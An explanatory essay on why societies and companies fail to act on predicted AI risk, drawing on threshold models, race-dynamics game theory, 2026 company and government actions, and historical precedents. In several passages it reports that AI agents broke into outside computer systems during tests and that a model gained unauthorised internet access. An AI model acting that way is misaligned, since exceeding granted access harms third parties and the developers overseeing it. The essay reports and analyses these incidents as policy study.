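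The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling dismissed the singularity, setting an example of calm that other people could copy. Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"* quotes him as writing that "all the symptoms are absent". He gave reasons that people could check, saying that computer hardware was not accelerating out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. He added that a singularity had "no business model" and that no major power group was interested in provoking one.

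This was useful evidence when Sterling wrote it, and a reader who knew his reasons could tell when they stopped applying. Companies now invest heavily in AI, and several say they want to build machines that outperform people at most work, so there is a business model for such machines, if not for a singularity. But someone who remembered only that a well-informed sceptic was unworried couldn't notice the change. If that person's calm then reassured others, people could still be accepting Sterling's conclusion years after the facts behind it had changed.

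Another weakness of his remark about power groups is that he treats the indifference of important people as a symptom, when they may have been indifferent because everyone else was.

### One person short of a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behaviour can be a poor guide to what its members want. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they join in. His main example was a riot, but the model works just as well for researchers deciding whether to call publicly for a halt to their own work.

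Suppose there are 100 researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The one with threshold 0 speaks out whatever the others do. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

If the person who needed one example needs two instead, the first researcher speaks out and nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and the two groups would look practically identical in a survey. Yet a visitor would see everyone speaking out in the original group and only one person in the other.

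Grace describes a similar process. A person who leaves a smoky building has risked their reputation on there being a fire, which makes leaving slightly less embarrassing for the next person. Once a few have left, they can support one another and stop caring what the people inside think. She also suggests using smaller rooms, because if a hundred people hear an alarm in groups of five, some groups will probably leave, and the others may see them go.

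Visibility matters as much as willingness in this model. If the researcher with threshold 1 moves to a safety team and tells nobody, the person with threshold 2 still sees only one example, and the process stops. Open letters, such as one signed by employees of AI companies, can help because everyone can count the names. A letter published only after 100 people have signed would help more, since nobody has to go first.

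The model is easy to misuse, because nobody can measure these thresholds in advance and almost any outcome fits some set of them. Real people also give some examples more weight than others. A famous scientist may influence someone as much as fifty strangers would, and a close friend may influence them more than the scientist. Still, the model shows that a lack of visible protest is poor evidence that few people are close to protesting.

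Fear of embarrassment explains the behaviour of professionals better than that of voters. A researcher who calls for a halt does so in front of colleagues and perhaps an employer, while voters cast their ballots in private. If embarrassment were the main obstacle for the public, alarm should show up in how people vote, but most voters put other issues first.

The most direct test of pluralistic ignorance would be to ask people how worried they think others are, but none of the polls described earlier included that question. If AI researchers guessed their colleagues' fears correctly, it would be hard to argue that one another's calm had misled them.

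### Whether warning shots end the waiting

Many people who expect AI to become dangerous have hoped for a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming but not catastrophic event that could show people a larger danger. In the threshold model, such an event might make everyone a little more willing to act. In the group where a single researcher had spoken out, all 100 would join in if the event lowered every threshold by one. But if the other 99 had each needed to see fifty people act first, the same event would not lead any of them to act. So a warning shot's effect depends on how close people already were to acting, as well as on how frightening it is.

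The incidents of 2026 were an early test. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, without the developers' authorisation. OpenAI paused some of its training, and newspapers covered the incidents widely.

Public fear of AI barely changed after the incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, about 62% of American voters feared that AI would get out of control, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

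The poll could have missed a small change. If each survey interviewed about 1,000 voters, a rise or fall of up to four percentage points could be due to chance. The poll could also have missed a change in how strongly people felt, since someone who went from uneasy to terrified would be counted as afraid both times. Most voters were already afraid, and the incidents may have confirmed what they expected.

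The incidents happened during tests and the companies reported them, which gave people who were not afraid reasons to stay calm. Suppose a voter thinks such incidents had a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 60% chance if it is manageable. If the voter was 50% confident that AI is hard to control, the news should raise that confidence only to 60%. Many people could shift that much and still give a pollster the same answer.

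Policy changed more than belief did. At the end of September, after the largest incidents became public, President Trump and six company heads signed the White House accord. The incidents may have made it easier for them to act, because a politician who asks for controls after a break-in looks less foolish than one who asked the year before. But the timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the accord, which also suited companies that preferred voluntary promises to binding law. OpenAI's pause is better evidence that incidents lead to action, because the company was responding to its own agents' behaviour.

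There is less evidence that the incidents changed the public's priorities. The press covered them widely, but AI still ranked near the bottom of voters' priorities a month after the accord. So far, the strongest response has come from a few people directly responsible for AI, who did not need the public to become more frightened before they acted.

The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 also changed American policy more than it changed what Americans knew. Most were already vaguely aware that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile, but the satellite made the danger hard to ignore. Within a year Congress had passed a large programme of spending on education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled. But America also responded by building rockets faster, and an alarming event in AI could likewise persuade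 a government to speed up its development.

People can also learn to ignore incidents that keep happening. Grace once lived in an Oxford dormitory where the fire alarm rang so many times in a short period that by the last time she was hardly worried about fire. If AI agents break into computer systems every few months and nothing terrible follows, people may come to see this as a normal part of using AI. That would be reasonable if the incidents were harmless, but a mistake if each new generation of agents could do more damage than the last.

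Grace's most practical suggestion is to decide on a response before the event. A dean can write a dormitory's evacuation rules without ever looking frightened in front of the students, and the students can leave without looking frightened because they are only obeying the rules. A legislature could similarly specify now what a company must do if its agents break into an outside system, such as stopping the training run until an independent inspector approves a restart. Officials would then not have to judge during a crisis whether they were overreacting. Legislators would still have to pass the law while things were calm, but those who think the danger unlikely would give up little by voting for it, since they would not expect it to be used.

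## Why governments and companies that see the danger carry on

Leaders who believe the prediction, care about the outcome and don't mind looking foolish may still press on if they expect a rival to do so. In this situation, called a *race dynamic*, each competitor takes risks it would rather avoid because it expects the others to take them.

### Two companies and one prize

In an invented example, two companies are trying to build the first superintelligence. If it is safe, the company that builds it gets 100 points and the other gets 20. If it isn't safe, everyone dies and both get nothing. Each company can be careful or race. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win, but a company that races against a careful one is certain to win.

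The chance of disaster is 5% if both companies are careful, so each can expect 0.95 × 60, or 57 points. If racing is moderately dangerous, the chance of disaster is 20% when one company races and 30% when both do. If racing is very dangerous, those chances are 50% and 60%. The table shows how many points one company can expect.

| Danger of racing | The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
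|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Be careful | 57 | 16 |
| Moderate | Race | 80 | 42 |
| High | Be careful | 57 | 10 |
| High | Race | 50 | 24 |

If the danger is moderate, a company does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Both therefore race and expect 42 points each, though they could have had 57 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Explaining the danger to the companies would not help, because they already know every number in the table.

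If the danger is high, a company does better to be careful when its rival is careful, but it still does better to race when its rival races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. With these numbers, a company should be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Enough trust can therefore lead both companies to be careful, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that trusts its rival completely gains by racing.

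More fear can make cooperation easier, but only if both companies feel it. A company that thinks the danger is moderate will race whatever its rival does. If the rival thinks the danger is high but knows the first company will race, it will race too, because it then gets 24 points for racing and 10 for holding back. Someone can therefore sincerely believe that a race has a 60% chance of killing everyone and still have a reason to join it.

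How the companies share the prize also matters. If the loser got 90 points instead of 20, being careful would be the better choice in every case, even with moderate danger.

### How much safety a race leaves

More than two companies are developing AI, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

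If a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if the figure is above 1. Safety therefore tends to fall as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) rises.

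When µ is 2, a team that takes no precautions can make up for half the largest possible gap in capability. For this value, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
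| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak will cut its precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the leader has a probability *s* of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the second team must lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile once *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead can be no safer than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

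However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When µ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

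In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers effectively didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores with each new AI model, so the industry has moved towards the more dangerous columns of the table. Some openness could still help, because the 2013 model's harmful information is about capability, while a company in a stag hunt needs to know how careful its rivals are. Inspectors could report on precautions without revealing research progress, though in practice the two may be hard to separate.

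The percentages come from a model in which every team judges the danger correctly, safety work always slows a team down and no government intervenes, so they are not forecasts. Some safety work may help a company win if its customers insist on reliable products.

### How belief speeds up the race

Belief in a near singularity makes winning seem more valuable. A company can live with a rival that has a better search engine, but perhaps not with one that controls the last invention people ever need to make. In the model, this belief raises *e*.

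Believing that a singularity is near can also remove a reason for restraint. Suppose the two companies in a prisoner's dilemma expect to face the same choice repeatedly, with the payoffs for moderate danger each time, and each will be careful until the other races. A company that races now gains 23 points (80 − 57) but loses 15 in every later round (57 − 42). Restraint can last if the chance of another round is always at least 61%. A company that expects the next model to settle everything expects no later rounds, so those losses don't deter it from racing.

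A belief can drive governments and companies to act even if it is false. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares the situation to a bank run, in which customers wrongly expect a bank to fail and cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He argues that the expectation of a singularity could cause a major upheaval before any singularity arrived. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives an example from the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme to advance AI, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field, but the programme failed by its own standards.

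The institute also blames people who warn of existential risk. It argues that by describing AI as all-powerful, they encourage the idea that America must keep it from China, and so help the companies they hope to restrain. This argument has some force, since a politician who hears that AI "could decide the future of humanity" can take that as a reason to get it first. But the payoff table shows that while fear of losing to a rival encourages racing, fear that nobody could control the machine encourages restraint. People who warn about AI have often raised both fears at once.

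### Nobody knows where the edge is

Even people who all want to avoid a catastrophe may fail if they don't know how much they need to do to prevent it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

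When players knew the threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. All ten avoided it in a version where the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In two other versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and players learned what it was only after they had paid. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%, and then lost when a spinning wheel set the threshold.

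The players who didn't know the threshold had pledged slightly more than those who did, but their groups bought only about half as many chips, because each player had less to gain from buying them. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose nine partners each bought 15 chips could save €6 by buying none, but would then lose €15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip above the hundredth lowered the risk of that loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also paid each player €0.05. A player who spent €1 on a chip therefore gained only €0.20 from it, although it was worth €2 to the ten players together.

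*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) adds that in theory cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty. With the payoffs from the 2012 experiment, where the possible thresholds spanned 100 chips, an extra chip is worth its price to the buyer only if that range is narrower than about 16 chips. A review of such experiments, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, finds that an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

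AI resembles the version of the experiment in which most groups failed. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it, so each company can believe that its next model will be below that level. The experiment also suggests that finding out where the danger begins might help more than settling exactly how bad the outcome would be. The comparison has limits, since the students bought their chips all at once, while companies can study each model before building the next. A government could also create a known threshold by fining any company that trained a model above a stated capability without certain safeguards. Companies would then know exactly what level of capability could lead to a fine, even if nobody knew what level was dangerous.

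### Who gains and who pays

A law needs political support, and the people who would lose from it may be better organised than those who would gain. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $10 billion each and be worth $300 to each of 340 million Americans. The total benefit is about twice the total cost, but each company has reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly any citizen would give up a day to support it.

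Company heads would die in an extinction too, but their gains could still outweigh the risk to themselves. Someone who stood to gain $1 billion by winning the race would have to value their own life at more than $100 billion to refuse a 1% risk of death on selfish grounds.

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported before the midterms that political action committees linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on candidates from both parties. That is a lot for a campaign, but the four largest spenders on data centres planned to spend as much on capital about every 40 minutes.

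AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund one that opposes strict state laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that committees that wanted faster development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In a poll that Common Dreams described, about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said AI money would make them less likely to support a candidate. A group that campaigns for AI regulation helped run the poll, so the true figure may be lower.

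Lobbyists may still succeed where voters aren't watching, for instance by changing a definition in a draft bill. But the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, argues that business loses power as an issue becomes politically important. The 2026 evidence suggests that lobbying explains weak or delayed laws better than it explains why no society has put AI first.

### Agreeing on what to do

People who want a positive singularity do not all want the same thing. In a 30 November 2026 essay, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise as their safeguards improved. UA.News reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than human control. A permanent limit would be a tragedy to someone who hopes that wise machines will one day govern better than people can, but someone who values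 self-government might see rule by machines as a catastrophe even if everybody were healthy and rich.

A society can also fail to settle on a policy when all its members have clear preferences. Suppose the choices are to race, to regulate or to stop, and three equal groups rank them differently:

- Optimists prefer racing to regulating, and regulating to stopping.
- Cautious people prefer regulating to stopping, and stopping to racing.
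- Opponents of big technology companies prefer stopping to racing, and racing to regulating, because they think regulation would leave the technology to a few giants.

Suppose a society is divided into three equal groups, and two of the three prefer racing to regulating AI, two prefer regulating to stopping, and two prefer stopping to racing. Whatever the society chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Opinion on AI may not divide this way, but fear that regulation would favour the largest companies is a real part of the argument. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't.

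Disagreement about which future to aim for is a better excuse for not pursuing a particular utopia than for ignoring the risk of extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Testing dangerous models and reporting accidents would make sense for most of the futures people hope for.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is almost exactly what the race model predicts, since a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

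On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for a coordinated slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. It is consistent for a company in a prisoner's dilemma to ask for a slowdown while continuing to build, though critics might call it hypocritical. Each company would rather have a rule that binds everyone than a race, but would rather race than be the only one to stop. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to acting on the agreement.

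Antitrust law may be another obstacle. A court might treat rival companies that agree to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, UA.News reports. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to Amodei's essay.

Some companies did slow down on their own, which a simple prisoner's dilemma does not predict. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its models gained unauthorised internet access in September. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. But a company whose agents might attack other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop them, including avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Those reasons also apply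 to Anthropic, which wrote in August that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks after similar incidents.

Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

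At the pace Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimated, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by about a quarter in six weeks. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice in a close race, though Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of it. The delay is evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But if Anthropic believes it is ahead, the delay also fits the race model and the company's own policy from February. A delay by a company that knew it was behind would be much stronger evidence against the race account.

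Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the essay, UA.News reports. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and an important index added them on the same day. Some observers think a slowdown would help the companies, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. If so, fear of disaster explains less of the companies' appeals for a slowdown than it seems to.

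The companies also have employees who fear the technology they are building. Some have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Ya Libnan reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A single engineer who stops work affects the race even less than a single company that does, because the employer can hire a replacement.

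### What the two governments did

Competition with China might explain why Washington hasn't passed a federal law binding all American companies. The race between those companies can't explain it, because such a law could end that race by binding them all at once. Trump has given competition with China as a reason. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also quotes him as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

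But Trump does not seem to share the fears that the race account assumes. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he described the technology as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful management, and said America would not allow any global regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Someone who sees the technology this way may refuse to slow down even without a rival, so his refusal comes partly from disbelief in the danger.

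In 2026 the United States both cooperated and competed with China. In September the two governments agreed to regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to a channel for reporting serious incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but did not say whether the reporting channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

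On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule took effect that was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

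The chip rule fits the race account well. The talks are only weak evidence against it, because neither side has given up much so far. A reporting channel doesn't slow anyone down, and satellites can't show whether a human or a machine gave an order to fire. But each side in a stag hunt needs evidence of the other's intentions, and small promises that both keep could provide some. Xi's appeal also weakens the claim that China would never accept limits, though a country that is behind has its own reasons to want the country ahead to slow down.

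### The case for carrying on

A careful company that drops out of the race may leave it to less careful ones. Anthropic has long justified its own work in this way. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of building the first superintelligence, with a 10% risk of disaster if it does, while any rival's would carry a 20% risk. Staying in the race then lowers the total risk from 20% to 17% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%).

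The calculation assumes that the careful company's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If competition from it adds four percentage points to every company's risk, including its own, the total is 21%, and it would have done better to leave. Even a three-point increase would cancel the benefit of staying. Nobody can measure this effect, and the people best placed to judge it work for the companies. Several companies consider themselves more careful than their rivals, so at least one must be wrong.

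A pause also delays whatever good AI would do, and a careful government should count the lives lost to that delay, as Jones did. This counts against long pauses that barely reduce the risk, but much less against a six-week delay. The argument also holds only if the benefits depend on the most dangerous systems, and existing models might already speed up medical research.

Companies often justify carrying on by saying that careless rivals would continue if they stopped. That gives a company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that would make its rivals stop too. A government that rejects such a rule at home must believe that foreign competitors would take advantage of it, or that the benefits of speed outweigh the danger.

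## When societies have acted before the harm

Societies have sometimes spent huge sums on other predicted dangers before anything went wrong, despite disbelief, delay and rivalry. Five cases suggest what makes societies mobilise in response to a prediction: the atomic bomb project, the year-2000 computer problem, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the first ten weeks of COVID-19, and the American response to the September 2001 terrorist attacks. In the last two, governments did little until people had died, so they help show what the earlier warnings lacked.

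### From $6,000 to $2 billion

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to "extremely powerful bombs". He believed Germany was already supporting such work. Roosevelt heard the case in October and set up a committee. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy, records that the government first spent money on the research in February 1940, and that the amount was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

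In the spring and summer of 1941, two scientific reviews disappointed Vannevar Bush, who organised research for the US government, because neither gave him any assurance that a bomb would be ready in time for the war he expected. Then he received a draft British report. According to its calculations, a bomb containing ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, existing aircraft could carry it, and it could be ready in about two years.

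On 9 October Bush took these findings to Roosevelt, who told him to hurry the research but not to begin production. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months later, and by the following spring Bush was short of time rather than money. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, puts the final cost at $2 billion and the peak workforce at about 125,000, nearly one in a thousand Americans.

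The warning had hardly changed since 1939, but Bush now knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and how long the work would take. The case therefore supports the weaker doubt about claim 3, that people hold back because nobody knows which effort would work. The war makes this less certain, since Roosevelt approved the research before Pearl Harbor and the factories afterwards.

The project also shows that a government can mobilise for something voters have never heard of. Officials kept the project secret from Congress, and Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds he could spend at his own discretion. AI's low rank in election polls is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for a determined president. But the secrecy hid a cost five times what Bush had guessed. It also allowed the bomb's purpose to shift, with very little discussion, from deterring Germany, which never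 had a serious programme to build one, to use against Japan.

The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for steering AI, because fear of a rival led America to build the bomb as fast as it could. The closest counterpart today is the AI companies' building programme, which is larger relative to the economy. The bomb took roughly 0.3% of American GDP a year from 1943 to 1945, while the four largest spenders on AI planned capital spending equal to over 2% of GDP for 2026. The war, rather than the bomb, reorganised the country. Brookings puts the cost of the bomb at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or 0.6% of the whole war's cost of about $3.3 trillion.

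### A deadline that anyone could check

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. According to the Department of Commerce, American companies and public agencies spent about $100 billion on finding and fixing these errors, though the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives $114 billion. Nextgov (1999) reports that spending began in 1995 and peaked at about $32 billion in 1998, or roughly 0.35% of that year's GDP. This was a real sacrifice, because the economy was close to full employment and the money would otherwise have gone to consumption or more productive investment.

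Nobody had lived through a failure of this kind, and there was no enemy to blame. The case therefore counts heavily against the claim that societies never act on predictions of unprecedented harm. It also weakens the theory that people ignore dangers that seem abstract and distant, since some organisations started paying five years ahead.

The Y2K prediction was unusually easy to act on. Everyone knew the date, and an engineer could set a computer's clock forward to see whether it failed, which nobody can do for a singularity. A bank that ignored the problem risked its own records and customers. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) puts the government's share at only about $8 billion, so most of the money came from businesses protecting themselves. They could act without an agreement with their competitors because having working computers on 1 January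 would give them an advantage over any company whose computers failed, whereas an AI company may lose ground by being careful.

### Thirteen years to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

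Rival states can therefore agree to restrain a profitable technology on the basis of a forecast, which weakens the claim that competition makes such agreements impossible. The treaty's benefits far exceeded its costs, however. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost America about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If America alone had made the cuts, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Unlike the company in a prisoner's dilemma, America was better off making the cuts regardless of what the others did.

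The treaty also restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Manufacturers were developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986, probably in part because it feared a law that would bind only American companies. The AI companies that endorsed a coordinated slowdown in 2026 expressed much the same preference for rules that also bind competitors. But some governments think AI might decide a war, which no government thought about CFCs.

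Countries also took thirteen years after the prediction to sign the treaty. At that speed, a warning about AI in 2026 would lead to a treaty in 2039, later than several of the forecasts of human-level AI described earlier.

### Ten weeks in 2020

China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and closed off the city on 23 January. A week later the World Health Organization declared its highest level of alert, but most Western governments did little more than restrict some travel and test people arriving from China. Italy's national lockdown took effect on 10 March, ten weeks after China's report, and most of Europe followed within two weeks.

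American spending changed just as abruptly. On 6 March President Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion to fight the virus. On 27 March he signed another providing about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of GDP. A democracy can evidently commit enough money for a reorganisation within weeks, at least for a while.

Hospitals in northern Italy had run out of beds in those three weeks, and people who had thought of Wuhan as far away could now imagine the same thing happening in their own town, even though the virus was no more dangerous than before. Each lockdown also made the next one less embarrassing to order. The case supports the explanations that people wait for others to react, or fail to feel a danger that seems remote.

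Investors also reacted late to COVID-19. The S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after Wuhan locked down, and then lost a third of its value in less than five weeks. If investors can underrate a danger that is weeks away and already in the newspapers, their apparent calm about AI is weak evidence about whether transformative AI is near.

Waiting for visible harm is especially risky when a danger grows fast. Suppose infections double every three days, 1% of infected people die, and death comes three weeks after infection. About 100 people will have been infected three weeks before the first death, and by the time of that death, seven doublings will have raised the number to 12,800. Kokotajlo estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months or so. That is much slower, but a law that takes two years to pass would still arrive after about six doublings.

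### How fast a priority fades

The pollster Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Terrorism shows how quickly the answer can change.

| When Gallup asked | Share naming terrorism | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 September 2001 | Under 0.5% | Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) |
| October 2001 | 46% | Gallup |
| November 2001 | 37% | Gallup |
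| September 2002 | 19% | RealClearWorld's *U.S. views on terrorism* (2010) |
| September 2006 | 11% | RealClearWorld |
| August 2010 | 1% | Gallup |
| September 2014 | 4% | Gallup |
| August 2026 | Under 1% | GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) |

Concern about the wider conflict faded just as fast. Gallup found that 64% of respondents named terrorism, national security or war in October 2001, but little more than a third did by January 2002.

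Congress approved $40 billion within three days of the September 11 attacks, set up a federal agency for airport security that November, and created the Department of Homeland Security a year later. Both agencies still exist, although hardly anyone now calls terrorism the country's main problem. Public attention may therefore need to be high only for a short time, provided that legislators use it to create something lasting. A commission had already recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, but Congress took up the idea only after the attacks. This supports Grace's advice to decide on a response before the event.

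The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, fewer than die on American roads in a typical month. Vivid harm and an identifiable enemy seem to have influenced the response far more than the number of deaths. But they did not guarantee a sensible response. The United States went on to invade Iraq, which had no part in the attacks.

### What voters reward

If the public loses interest this quickly, a politician who prevents a disaster may get no credit for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. For the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared the vote for the president's party in more than 3,000 counties with federal disaster spending there in the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences, and controlled for lasting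 differences between counties and for the national result in each election.

Increasing disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent nearly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved $7.37 in that cycle. They reduced the value of savings by about a third for every four years of delay, because defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Over successive cycles, the discounted savings total about $15 per dollar spent ($5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + …).

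Given the statistical uncertainty in the estimate, the true figure for the first cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 would be a good return. An extra dollar would also probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

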